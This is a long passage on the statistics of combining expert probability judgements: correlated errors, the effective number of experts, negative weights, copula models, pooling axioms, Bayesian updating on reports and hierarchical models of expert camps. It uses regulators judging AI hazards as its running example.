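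Weatherson also works through a case with a known overlap. An urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles, one of which has been secretly marked. Two experts each see a jar containing the marked marble and nine others, and each estimates the probability that the marked marble is white. An expert who counts seven white marbles in her jar says 70%. If the jars have only the marked marble in common, apart from chance repeats, two reports of 70% justify a probability of 84%. If the jars are identical, the reports justify only 70%. Between these cases, Weatherson found that the justified probability rises almost in a straight line with the number of marbles replaced between the first jar and the second, so two reports of 70% from experts who share about half their evidence justify about 77%.

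### The effective number of experts

For a panel that estimates a quantity, one number can summarize the effect of dependence. Suppose each of n experts makes an error with variance s², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the panel's mean = s² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The mean of k independent experts would have a variance of s²/k. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the panel is worth:

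effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten experts with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 provide as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. As the number of experts n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation can provide more information than two independent experts.

| Correlation ρ | 2 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts | 30 experts | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
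| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) called the upper bounds "remarkably low" and found that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly. If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ = 0.5, the second expert adds the equivalent of 1/3 of an independent expert, and the tenth adds 1/55.

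An organiser should therefore care more about whom to add than about how many. An eleventh expert from the same circle would add only 1/66 as much information as an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the panel's. If the outsider's typical error were three times as large, her contribution would fall to 1/9 of its size, which is still about seven times the insider's.

The effective number of experts also applies to forecasts of an event, if the experts are equally good and every pair is equally correlated. Together, their reports shift the log-odds by the average effect of a single report multiplied by the effective number. Here ρ is the correlation between two experts' reports, measured only among dangerous systems or only among safe ones. In the opening example, one report of 10% adds 2.4 to the log-odds of a decision maker who began at 1%. With ρ = 0.5, five experts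 count as 1.67 independent ones, so if all five report 10%, they add 4.0 and the posterior is 35%.

| Prior | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.9% | 89% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 10% |

### Where the correlation comes from

In the error model x_i = θ + b + e_i, the experts' errors are correlated because every report contains the same bias b. If the individual errors e_i are independent of each other and of b, then

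ρ = var(b) / [var(b) + var(e)]

where var(b) measures the decision maker's uncertainty about the shared bias. A bias of known size adds nothing to ρ, because the decision maker can subtract it. If b and e_i each have a standard deviation of 1, ρ is 0.5. The mean of an enormous panel would then still have a standard deviation of 1, all of it from b.

A panel can have a low ρ just because its experts' individual errors are large. If the standard deviation of those errors rises to 3, ρ falls to 0.1 and the ceiling rises from 2 to 10. The shared bias still limits the panel exactly as much as before, and it takes more experts to get close to that limit.

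Shared reading has a similar effect. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) analysed experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. In a simple version, each study measures θ with an independent error, and each expert reports the average of the studies she has read. If two experts have each read four equally precise studies, and two of those studies are the same for both, their errors have a correlation of 2/4 = 0.5. The fraction of evidence that experts share is therefore a rough guide to ρ, and it's easier to ask them about that fraction than about a correlation.

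Together these two experts have read six different studies, but their reports are worth only 5.3 studies. Averaging the reports gives each study that both experts read twice the weight of a study that only one read, and a decision maker who hears only two numbers can't undo this. Zeckhauser (1971), in an earlier paper also called *Combining Overlapping Information*, dealt with this problem, where nobody can identify which observations overlap. A decision maker who can get the studies, or a list of them with their results, can use the evidence from all six. Babic and colleagues accept that without such information, their method of subtracting shared cases can't give an answer and can only check which answers are reasonable.

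The decision maker has usually read some of the same studies as the experts. In the earlier example of Morris's rule, the prior was centred on −6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the expert's distribution on −4 with a standard deviation of 1. If one study has a standard deviation of 2, the prior carries as much information as one study and the expert's opinion as much as four. If the decision maker's study is not among the expert's four, there are five studies in total, and the posterior is centred on −4.4 as before. If it is among them, the expert has already taken it into account, so the decision maker should drop their own prior and adopt −4, with a standard deviation of 1. The yes-man in Valsecchi's survey has read only the decision maker's one study, so the posterior should stay at −6 with a standard deviation of 2. To tell these cases apart, the decision maker should write down what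 the prior is based on before the panel reports.

### When an expert gets a negative weight

So far the experts have been equally accurate, so each gets the same weight, and the correlation affects only how confident the decision maker should be. If some are more accurate than others, it also affects the weights. Clemen and Winkler (1986) give the general formula. For two experts whose errors have standard deviations s1 and s2, it reduces to

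weight of expert 1 = (s2² − ρ·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2ρ·s1·s2)

and expert 2 gets the remainder. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5. If the errors are independent, the better expert gets a weight of 0.69. At ρ = 0.5 she gets 0.86. At ρ = 0.67 she gets all the weight, and at ρ = 0.8 she gets 1.24 while the other expert gets −0.24.

With these weights, the estimate can fall outside the range of the reports. If the first (better) expert states log-odds of −4 (1.8%) and the second states −3 (4.7%), the combined estimate is −4.24, or 1.4%. This happens because at ρ = 0.8 the second expert tends to make larger versions of the first expert's mistakes, overestimating by 1.2 on average when the first overestimates by 1. So when the second expert's number is higher, both are probably too high, and the decision maker should go below the first expert's number by 0.24 of the gap between them.

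A negative weight can also remove double counting. Suppose Anna and Ben have each read the same public study and a different private study, while Carla has read only the public one. Averaging Anna's and Ben's reports counts the public study twice. Two-thirds of Anna's report plus two-thirds of Ben's, minus one-third of Carla's, equals the plain average of the three studies. Carla's weight is negative even though she is honest and competent, because subtracting part of her report removes the extra count of the public study.

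Finding the ideal weights requires knowing the correlation. In the example with ρ = 0.8, they reduce the standard deviation of the error by 2%, from 1 for the better expert alone to 0.98. If the correlation is really 0.5, the same weights increase it by 10%, to 1.10, slightly worse than the 1.09 of a plain average. The weights can also lower the combined estimate when an expert raises hers, which few regulators could defend. If the second expert raises her estimate to 50% while the first stays at 1.8%, the combined estimate drops to 0.7%.

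Twelve calibration questions would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the measured value were 0.8, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.94, and the better expert's weight could range from 0.81 to 1.97, even if the decision maker knew both standard deviations exactly. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, say this instability is an important reason weighted averages that try to account for accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly in practice. *Combining Forecasts: Operational Adjustments to Theoretically Optimal Rules* shows that the best strategy changes when the forecaster must estimate the variances and covariances from past forecasts.

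A decision maker with little data can avoid most of this by assuming that the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated. The weights are then equal for any correlation ρ, and a mistake about ρ makes the posterior too narrow or too wide but doesn't push the panel's estimate outside the range of the reports. However, a more accurate expert gets no extra influence.

### Separating each expert's quality from their dependence

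These formulas assume normally distributed errors. Jouini and Clemen (1996), in *Copula Models for Aggregating Expert Opinions*, developed a method that works for distributions of any shape. The decision maker first describes each expert separately, including the expert's bias and precision, and then uses a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, to describe how the experts depend on each other.

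Write h_i(θ) for the height of expert i's distribution at a possible value θ, and H_i(θ) for the probability she gives to values below it. The posterior is then proportional to

prior × h_1(θ) × … × h_n(θ) × c[1 − H_1(θ), …, 1 − H_n(θ)]

If the experts are independent, the copula term c is 1, and the decision maker multiplies their distributions. Otherwise c depends on where θ falls in each expert's distribution. Jouini and Clemen used Frank's copula, which has a single parameter for the strength of dependence. With two moderately dependent experts (a Kendall's tau of 0.5), c is about 1.6 at a value that both consider the median, 2.8 at a value that both place at their 10th percentile, and 0.06 at a value that one places at her 10th percentile and the other at her 90th. The last figure is low because experts who tend to err together seldom err in opposite directions. If both experts state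 the same distribution, the copula raises the tails relative to the middle, which makes the posterior wider than it would be under independence.

To set the parameter, the decision maker asks someone who knows the experts to imagine two of them estimating two quantities, and to give the probability that both experts' errors will be higher on the second quantity than on the first, or both lower. An answer of 50% means no dependence, and 75% corresponds to a tau of 0.5. This probability is easier to think about than a copula parameter, but it is still subjective. In *Decoupled Copula Models*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Save (2025) also points out that the method considers only dependence between the experts' medians. It would miss a case where two experts agree about the typical outcome for independent reasons but underestimate the worst case for the same reason.

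In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) found the model's performance mixed in two panels and noted two further limitations. The model assumes that every pair of experts is equally dependent. And if one expert gives a value zero probability, the result does too, whatever the others think, which would give anyone who calls a rare catastrophe impossible a veto. A normal copula lets dependence differ between pairs but doesn't remove the veto. In *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, Clemen and Reilly (1999) built joint distributions from subjective judgements about each variable and the correlation between each pair, which would require 45 correlations for ten experts.

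### How dependent real experts are

Most of the direct evidence comes from a collection of expert panels at TU Delft, whose members answered calibration questions as well as the questions of interest. Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value. In a nuclear safety study of how released material disperses, the average correlation between experts on this measure was about 0.55. All eight experts missed on the same side in 10 of the 23 calibration questions. If they had erred independently, each too high or too low as often as they actually were, we would expect this on fewer than one question. In a panel of five property investment managers, the average correlation was 0.32. If the sizes of the errors were correlated to the same degree, the eight safety experts would be worth about 1.6 independent ones and the five managers about 2.2.

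Kallen and Cooke rejected independence in about half of the 26 panels they report, and thought this might be less dependence than many people expected. But they rejected it in ten of the 11 panels with at least 19 calibration questions, and in only two of the 15 with fewer. Fewer than 19 questions may have been too few to reveal dependence, so the overall figure probably understates how common it is.

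Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined all the studies in the TU Delft database. He found correlations between experts more often than correlations among a single expert's answers. Where experts were correlated, models that included the correlation produced better forecasts.

Save's results are less encouraging. He used 47 studies with 446 experts and 548 questions, fitted each model to all but one of a study's questions, and tested it on the question left out. Frank's copula described the experts' errors on that question better than independence did in 44.4% of cases and worse in 55.6%, though in 92 cases it gave the errors more than five times the likelihood that independence did. Save interpreted the overall result as overfitting, with the model learning accidental patterns from too few questions. A more cautious method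 that stayed closer to independence did better in 38.7% of cases and worse in 24.0%. But modelling the dependence made little difference to the final estimates, and Save concluded that most of the improvement came from correcting the experts' biases.

The two findings are compatible because Wilson found the improvement in studies where the experts were correlated, while Save's figures cover all his studies. Experts can be dependent even when their dependence is too hard to estimate from a dozen questions. For AI hazards, there are no past outcomes to estimate it from, so the decision maker has to judge how dependent the experts are.

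In experiments, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared several ways of asking people for the correlation between two variables. Direct answers varied less than correlations derived from other kinds of question, and averaging the results of several methods could improve the estimates further. A decision maker could state a correlation for the panel directly, make a second estimate from the share of evidence the experts have in common, and average the two. If the stated correlation is 0.7 and the experts share half their evidence, the average is 0.6, and ten experts provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

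## Is updating on opinions better justified than averaging them?

According to the argument for updating, a decision maker who hears an expert say 10% learns that someone with that expert's training and evidence gave that number. A rational person responds to a new fact by conditioning on it, which means adopting the probability they had already assigned to the hazard on the supposition that the fact was true. The posterior therefore follows from the decision maker's joint prior, the probabilities they gave beforehand to every combination of the truth about the hazard and the experts' reports. If this is right, nobody needs a separate rule for combining opinions, and an average is correct only when it matches the result of conditioning.

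### Are reports facts like any others?

In *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) studied a decision maker who would adopt any one expert's probability if it were the only one they heard. Simon French, who commented on the paper, wanted to treat experts' statements as data, even when phrased as probabilities, and to reserve the language of belief for the decision maker.

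In their reply, Dawid and colleagues called this analogy with ordinary data too facile. A thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what the person looking at it believes, but a decision maker who already thinks a system is probably dangerous should expect a good expert to think so too, so the likelihood depends on the prior. Suppose the decision maker would adopt whatever probability the expert gave. If they start at 10% and she says 50%, their odds rise from 1/9 to 1, so they must think she is 9 times as likely to say this about a dangerous system as about a safe one. If they start at 1%, they must think she is 99 times as likely to.

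Dennis Lindley, another commentator, had found this strange because statisticians usually choose the likelihood without looking at the prior. He came to accept it because a prior presumably changes when new information arrives, and an expert who hasn't seen that information no longer knows everything the decision maker knows. He advised sharing everything with the experts. So a regulator can't simply borrow a likelihood from someone with a different prior, but this doesn't stop the report from being evidence.

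Weatherson uses his jars of marbles to defend the next step, from learning a fact to conditioning on it. An expert who says 70% has revealed that her jar of ten marbles holds seven white ones. Anyone who accepts conditioning must condition on that count, so someone who pools opinions instead would have to give up conditioning on marbles as well. The step is harder to justify when nobody can reconstruct the evidence behind an opinion. It also works only for reports that the decision maker had thought possible. If an expert describes a route to catastrophe that the decision maker had never considered, the decision maker has a reason to rebuild the model, but conditioning provides no method for doing so.

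Averaging conflicts with conditioning in a case where it seems natural. Suppose a decision maker would adopt either of two experts' probabilities if they heard only that expert, and plans to take the mean if they hear both. The first expert says 70%, so the decision maker is now at 70%. They must expect their probability after the second report to average 70% too, or they would have reason to move already. Since they plan to take the mean of 70% and the second report, they must expect the second report to average 70%. The same holds for every number the first expert might give, and with the experts swapped. If q1 and q2 are the two reports, the expected value of q1q2 must then equal that of q1² and that of q2², so the expected value of (q1 − q2)² is zero. The plan is therefore coherent only if the decision maker is certain that the experts will agree.

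A coherent linear formula for such experts has to include the prior, and Dawid and colleagues show that the weights can't all be positive. One example is q1 + q2 − prior, where q1 and q2 are the experts' reports. The formula subtracts the prior once because both reports already include it. With a prior of 10% and reports of 20% and 30%, it gives 40%.

### Rules with attractive properties

The rival approach is to list the properties that a good combining rule should have and work out which rules have them. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed the theory at the time, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives a later account.

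Marginalisation requires that the combined probability of an event stay the same when the organisers add or remove other events. If the panel puts the chance that the next serious AI-enabled attack is biological at 20%, that figure shouldn't change when the organisers split "not biological" into "cyber" and "other".

External Bayesianity requires a pooling rule to give the same answer whether shared evidence is applied before or after pooling. If a published test triples everyone's odds of danger, tripling each expert's odds and then pooling them must give the same result as pooling first and then tripling the pooled odds.

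Both properties protect a committee from manipulation. Dietrich and List point out that under the first, nobody can shift the result for one event by changing the agenda, and under the second, nobody can shift it by choosing when to release information.

The two conflict. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the only rules that satisfy marginalisation and preserve unanimous opinions are weighted arithmetic averages with the same weights for every event. Organisers can't give a virologist more weight on biological attacks and a security researcher more weight on cyberattacks, because the combined probabilities might not add up to 1.

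An arithmetic average violates external Bayesianity unless one expert has all the weight. If two experts give probabilities of 10% and 50%, their mean is 30%, and tripling its odds gives 56%. Tripling each expert's odds first gives 25% and 75%, with a mean of 50%.

Averaging log-odds gives 50% in either order. For more than two outcomes, the general version is the geometric pool, which takes a geometric average of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1. It satisfies external Bayesianity, and *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) identified all the other rules that do. But it violates marginalisation. Suppose two experts both give "biological" 20%. The first gives "cyber" 72% and "other" 8%, and the second gives the reverse. The geometric pool puts "biological" at 20% if the organisers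 list only "biological" and "not biological", but at 29% if they list all three outcomes.

A committee that insists on both properties and on respecting unanimity must therefore let one expert decide. Genest similarly proved that two appealing axioms of group rationality produce a consensus that ignores all but one opinion.

Another impossibility result concerns the plausible requirement that the combined opinion treat two events as independent whenever every expert does. Suppose one expert gives each of two accidents a 10% chance, another gives each a 50% chance, and both consider the accidents independent. Their joint probabilities are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. But the averaged chance of each accident is 30%, so independence would require a joint probability of 9%. Dietrich and List report that arithmetic, geometric and multiplicative pools all fail this requirement unless one expert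 dictates the result. They also doubt that a rule should meet it when the experts' agreement about independence is accidental. A Bayesian can also object that if one of these experts is probably right and the decision maker doesn't know which, the first accident is evidence for the more pessimistic expert and so raises the chance of the second.

Lindley objected to the whole procedure, writing in his comment on Dawid and colleagues that inventing a rule "smacks of adhockery". He preferred a precept he had learnt from Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability: think about your probabilities, then stop thinking and calculate. On this view, marginalisation and external Bayesianity are not requirements in themselves. Whether the posterior satisfies them depends on the joint prior, and often the posterior shouldn't satisfy them.

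The three kinds of attack show why marginalisation can fail. Suppose the decision maker starts with a probability of one third for each kind, and the two experts have independent evidence. If both experts give "biological" 20% and split the rest evenly, the posterior for "biological" is 11%. If one expert instead gives the other two kinds 72% and 8%, and the other expert gives them 8% and 72%, the posterior for "biological" is 26%, because each alternative now has an expert who almost rules it out. The posterior therefore depends on how the experts divide the remaining 80%, which marginalisation would require the decision maker to ignore.

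External Bayesianity fails for a different reason. Suppose everyone starts with a prior of 10%, and two experts with separate evidence each report 25%. Each has tripled the odds, so the decision maker's posterior is 50%. Then news arrives that triples the odds for everyone. The prior becomes 25%, both experts report 50%, and the posterior is 75%, the same as if the decision maker had applied the news to the earlier 50%. But if private evidence alone had taken each expert from 10% to 50%, the posterior would be 90%. No rule that takes only the two reports of 50% as input can give both answers. Conditioning gives the same result whether the news comes before or after the reports are combined, because it also keeps track of the prior.

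### How the experts' evidence is related

Weatherson rejects pooling rules as a replacement for updating, a constraint on it, or even an approximation to it. His three cases, all with a prior of 50%, show how much the right answer depends on the relation between the experts' evidence.

The first two are the marble cases described earlier, one with independent jars and one with jars that overlap by a known amount. Exact calculation for overlapping jars is laborious, but Weatherson found a simple approximation. It takes a weighted average of the geometric pool, which would be right if the experts shared all their evidence, and the result of the formula for independent experts. The weight on the second is the proportion of evidence that is separate. For reports of 60% and 80%, the two methods give 71% and 86%, so if the experts share half their evidence, the combined probability should be about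 78%.

In the third case, one expert knows more, but the decision maker can't tell which. A coin toss decides who sees a jar of 20 marbles and reports her probability to the nearest 10%. The organiser then removes ten unmarked marbles and shows the rest to the other expert. The decision maker's best response is roughly to adopt whichever report is further from the prior.

| Relation between the experts' evidence | Reports of 70% and 70% | Reports of 60% and 80% | Reports of 40% and 80% |
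| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| Half shared (approximation) | 77% | 78% | 67% |
| One expert knows more, unclear which | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Arithmetic mean, for comparison | 70% | 70% | 60% |

The bolder report prevails in the third case because a rational expert needs strong evidence to move far from the prior, and the expert with the milder view probably hasn't seen that evidence. However, Weatherson assumes that the experts are rational. Overconfidence can also move an expert far from the prior, so a regulator who always followed the boldest opinion about AI would often be relying on the least careful expert.

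None of the cases covers experts who know each other's opinions and still disagree, which Weatherson calls the biggest open question. In models like his, a theorem by Robert Aumann implies that such experts must end up agreeing. Weatherson suspects that nobody can rationally be disposed to defer to two experts who agree to disagree. The public dispute over existential risk from AI looks like that situation, so a decision maker probably has to model the experts' biases rather than take either expert's number at face value.

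Lindley suggested avoiding the problem by telling the second expert what the first one said and then adopting the second expert's opinion. Dawid and colleagues answered that this only passes the problem to the second expert, who now needs a way to combine the two opinions.

Dietrich and List reach a similar conclusion by starting from the pooling rules. If the experts have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, geometric pooling is reasonable. If each has private information on top of a common background, the decision maker should multiply the experts' probabilities and correct for the shared prior, which gives the same result as Weatherson's formula for independent experts. If some experts share information that others lack, the decision maker needs a more complicated rule.

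They think arithmetic averaging can be defended as a fair procedure but not as a way of reflecting the evidence. A body that has to represent its panel's views might therefore choose the average, while a regulator who wants to know whether a system is dangerous needs a different reason to use it. They place the supra-Bayesian approach outside these families and call it radically Bayesian. From that perspective it is natural and perhaps even rationally required, but they say it is unclear where the rich model it needs could come from or how a group could agree on it.

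### When an average is an update

Some averages do result from conditioning. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) considers a decision maker who has a prior and can state the average report they expect from each expert, but nothing else about the distribution of the reports. It requires a formula for the posterior that is coherent whatever the rest of that distribution is.

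With one expert, it is easy to see why the formula must be a straight line. Suppose the decision maker expects her reports to average μ. Her reports might take only two values, one below μ and one above it. The two posteriors, weighted by the chances of those reports, must average to the prior. The straight line joining them therefore passes through the prior at μ. This has to hold for every such pair of values, which is possible only if all the posteriors lie on one line:

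posterior = prior + λ × (report − μ)

With several experts, the updated probability is the prior plus a term λ_i × (report_i − μ_i) for each expert. If every μ_i equals the prior, the result is a weighted average of the prior and the reports. The λ_i are the coefficients from a linear regression of the event on the reports, and some can be negative.

Suppose the prior is 10%, the decision maker expects an alarmist expert's reports to average 20%, and λ is 0.5. A report of 50% then gives 25%, a report of 20% leaves the prior at 10%, and a report of 5% gives 2.5%. Here λ can't exceed 0.5, because a report of zero would otherwise give a negative probability. With a prior of 0.1% and an expected report of 1%, the limit would be 0.1. The formula can therefore give only a small weight to an expert who usually overstates a rare hazard.

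Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, worked backwards from the average to the likelihoods it implies. Suppose a decision maker thinks a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, expects the expert's reports to average 10%, and gives her half the weight. If she says 100%, they move to 55%, which means they treat that report as 11 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one. If she says 0%, they move only to 5%, which means they treat that report as about half as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one. No reassurance from her, however confident or well supported, can take them below 5%. That limit may suit someone who distrusts reassurances, but many people who average probabilities probably don't know they are assuming it.

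For an expert who always gives a nearly certain verdict, Romeijn shows that the weight equals the probability that she calls a dangerous system dangerous, minus the probability that she calls a safe one dangerous. The weight of 0.5 in the last example fits an expert who would call 55% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones dangerous. Romeijn suggests finding the weight by asking the decision maker about the expert's two possible errors, calling a dangerous system safe and calling a safe one dangerous. The alarm example needed the same judgements, so a decision maker who chooses to average still has to make them.

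Genest and Schervish also derived a product formula for conditionally independent experts, which they restated in their comment on Dawid and colleagues. The decision maker first corrects each report with the straight line above. The corrected figures then go into the formula that Weatherson derives for independent experts, which multiplies the prior odds by each expert's odds divided by the prior odds. If the alarmist says 50%, her corrected figure is 25%, which triples the prior odds from 1/9 to 1/3. If a second expert's corrected figure is also 25%, the odds triple again to 1, and the posterior is 50%. The average of the two corrected figures would be 25%.

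### Does anyone have a joint prior?

The argument at the start of the section depends on the decision maker already having probabilities for every combination of truth and reports, which real people don't have. Ten experts who can each only raise an alarm or stay silent can produce 1,024 patterns of reports. A full likelihood assigns a probability to each pattern for a dangerous system and again for a safe one, which takes 2,046 independent numbers. The decision maker would need far more if the experts stated probabilities. Dawid and colleagues called the psychological effort of assessing such distributions "mind-boggling". If the decision maker makes up the numbers when asked, it is hard to see why rationality requires anyone to follow the result.

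One reply is that the alternatives need the same kind of judgements but hide them. *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004) quotes Genest and Zidek's verdict that expert weights discriminate between experts only "in vague, somewhat ill defined ways". Equal weights avoid the need to choose a weight for each expert, but they still imply beliefs about the experts, as Romeijn's likelihoods show.

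Another reply is that the decision maker can update with much less than the full joint prior. Genest and Schervish need two numbers for each expert. Dietrich gets the likelihoods by asking each expert for two probabilities, one based on the shared information alone and one based on everything she knows. The ratio of the two odds shows how strong she thinks her private evidence is, without her having to reveal it. Suppose three experts agree after discussion that the published evidence supports 5%, and their private evidence moves them to 10%, 10% and 3%. If their private evidence is independent, the posterior is 12%, higher than any of their final answers, whose mean is 7.7%. The method assumes that experts can separate what they know privately from what everyone knows, and it accepts each expert's assessment of her own evidence.

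Dawid and colleagues preferred to ask directly what the decision maker would believe after each possible report, and to use probability theory to check the answers. Suppose a decision maker who gives a hazard a 10% probability thinks an expert is equally likely to say 5% or 40%, and would move to 5% in the first case and 30% in the second. Those posteriors average 17.5% when they should average 10%, so at least one of the judgements has to change. This check doesn't require likelihoods, and it catches some invented numbers.

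A decision maker with private information can defend almost any likelihood as coherent, though. Genest and Schervish proved that any joint distribution for an expert's report and the event is compatible with the decision maker having once been ready to adopt the expert's opinion and having since learnt something the expert doesn't know. Dawid and colleagues even found that if any coherent formula exists for a given distribution of reports, there is also one that always gives the event a probability of 0 or 1. This makes sense in their example, where two experts each hold half of the evidence and only the two halves together settle the question. But a decision maker can't determine from coherence alone whether their own panel is like that.

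The argument of principle succeeds against averaging as a general rule, because it shows that the right combination depends on facts about the experts that an average leaves out. It doesn't show that a newly invented likelihood would come closer to the truth than a plain average, which is an empirical question about how well people judge experts. A likelihood is most suspect when the decision maker chooses it after seeing the reports, since they can then pick one that gives the answer they wanted. Dawid and colleagues compare assessing the joint distribution at that stage to assessing a prior after seeing the data. A regulator can avoid this by writing down the expected reports, the error rates and the assumed overlap in evidence before the panel answers.

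## Can the panel's own answers show how reliable its members are?

A decision maker without calibration questions can still compare the experts with one another. If their stated log-odds range from −9 to −2, at least one expert must be off by 3.5 or more, whatever the truth is. After enough questions, an erratic expert or a habitual alarmist will also stand out. But the decision maker can't detect a mistake the whole panel shares from the answers alone, because it shifts them all together, just as a different truth would.

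### Why more experts don't help

In the error model, x_i = θ + b + e_i, subtracting one expert's report from another's gives

x_i − x_j = e_i − e_j

The truth θ and the shared bias b both cancel when we subtract one member's answer from another's, so disagreement within the panel measures only the individual errors. The panel's mean approaches θ + b as the panel grows, but we can't tell from it how much of that sum is bias.

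Suppose the mean of a very large panel settles at log-odds of −4, a probability of 1.8%. The true value θ may be −4 with no shared bias b, or −6 (0.25%) with a shared bias of +2. Any given set of reports is as likely in one case as in the other, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1. Statisticians say that θ and b are not identifiable from the reports.

Bayes' theorem still gives an answer, because the decision maker has a prior for b as well as for θ. Let the prior for θ be a normal distribution with centre c and standard deviation t, and the prior for b a normal distribution with centre b0 and standard deviation u. If the panel is so large that it fixes the sum S = θ + b, the posterior for θ has

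centre = c + (S − b0 − c) × t² / (t² + u²)

variance = t²u² / (t² + u²)

The table uses a prior for θ centred on −6 with a standard deviation of 2, a panel mean of −4, and a shared bias that is as likely to be upward as downward (b0 = 0).

| Standard deviation of the shared bias (u) | Posterior centre | As a probability | Posterior standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −4.1 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
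| 1 | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0.9 |
| 2 | −5.0 | 0.67% | 1.4 |
| 4 | −5.6 | 0.37% | 1.8 |

In the second row, an unlimited panel is worth exactly as much as the single calibrated expert in the earlier example of Morris's rule. In the last row, it reduces the decision maker's standard deviation only from 2 to 1.8. The decision maker can't tell from the reports which row to use.

Asking the panel more questions doesn't reveal a bias that all its members share. If that bias is the same on every question, adding 1 to it and subtracting 1 from every true value leaves all the reports unchanged. More questions do show which experts usually give higher answers than their colleagues and which are erratic. With three experts whose errors are independent, the decision maker can also work out each one's error variance, because the variance of the difference between two experts' answers is the sum of their error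 variances.

Suppose that over many questions the difference between Alice's and Chloe's answers has a variance of 2, while the difference between Ben's answers and each of theirs has a variance of 8. If their errors are independent, Alice and Chloe each have an error variance of 1 and Ben has 7, so weighting by precision would give Ben a weight of 7%. But the same differences would arise if all three had an error variance of 4, with 3 of it coming from a source that Alice and Chloe share. Ben would then be as accurate as the others, and his ideal weight would be 47% because his information is separate from theirs.

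Scientists who combine computer simulations have the same problem. *Multi-model ensembles for ecosystem prediction* (2017) calls the gap between the simulators' consensus and the truth a "shared discrepancy", and points out that the people who build climate simulators often contribute to several of them. *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) writes the truth as a known multiple of the simulators' shared mean plus a separate discrepancy term. It updates first on the simulators and then on measurements of the real climate, which can show that the simulators are all wrong in the same direction. A panel on AI catastrophes supplies data only for the first of these updates.

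### Experts in groups

Panels often split into camps, and a decision maker who ignores this lets the largest camp dominate the average. Hierarchical models account for the camps by describing the reports at two levels. On the log-odds scale, each expert's report varies around the centre of her camp with variance v_W (within camps), and each camp's centre varies around a common centre μ with variance v_B (between camps). The decision maker puts priors on μ and the two variances, then updates them all together using Bayes' theorem.

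The mean report of a group with n members varies around μ with variance

v_B + v_W / n

and the group's weight is inversely proportional to this. Adding members reduces only the second term. If both variances are 1, a group of eight has a variance of 1.125 and a group of two has a variance of 1.5, so their weights are 57% and 43%, compared with 80% and 20% in a plain average. If v_B is zero, the grouping makes no difference. If v_B is much larger than v_W, every group counts about the same, however many experts the organisers recruited from it.

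The reports usually provide much more information about v_W than about v_B. Ten experts in two groups allow many comparisons within groups but only one between groups, so the prior for v_B largely determines how much weight a small group gets.

Lipscomb, Parmigiani and Hasselblad used hierarchical modelling to combine expert judgements in 1998. In *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation* (2012), Albert, Donnet and colleagues proposed a general version that allows for dependence between experts. They applied it to the response of mice to different doses of the bacterium *Listeria*, modelling variation between and within experts. They also applied it to the time PhD students take to submit their theses, which required a third level in the model.

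None of these levels separates the truth θ from the shared bias b. The groups scatter around the common centre μ, which equals θ + b in the error model, so a decision maker who treats μ as the truth assumes that b is zero.

### Eight experts against two

In *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023), Wilson, Farrow and colleagues present a hierarchical method that needs no calibration questions. They argue that such questions are hard to choose and add to the experts' work, and that weighting by performance often gives one expert all the weight. Their method follows a probabilistic Delphi process, in which experts give their answers and reasons, read everyone else's with the names removed, and revise their own. The organisers then group the experts by the reasons they gave in the final round.

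For a one-off event, the model uses beta distributions, which the Bernoulli model also used. If p is the common probability, p_g the probability for group g, and p_ig the report of expert i in that group, then

p_ig ~ Beta(n_W × p_g, n_W × (1 − p_g))

p_g ~ Beta(n_B × p, n_B × (1 − p))

The numbers n_W and n_B work like sample sizes. A larger n_W means experts stay closer to their group's probability, and a larger n_B means groups stay closer to the common probability. The variance of a report around its group's probability is p_g(1 − p_g)/(n_W + 1). For a group at 30%, the standard deviation is 14 percentage points when n_W is 10 and 4.6 when n_W is 100.

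Wilson and colleagues state openly that the model centres the experts' probabilities on the true probability, which is the assumption that b is zero. A group's probabilities may be too high or too low, but the model has no term for an error that all its members share.

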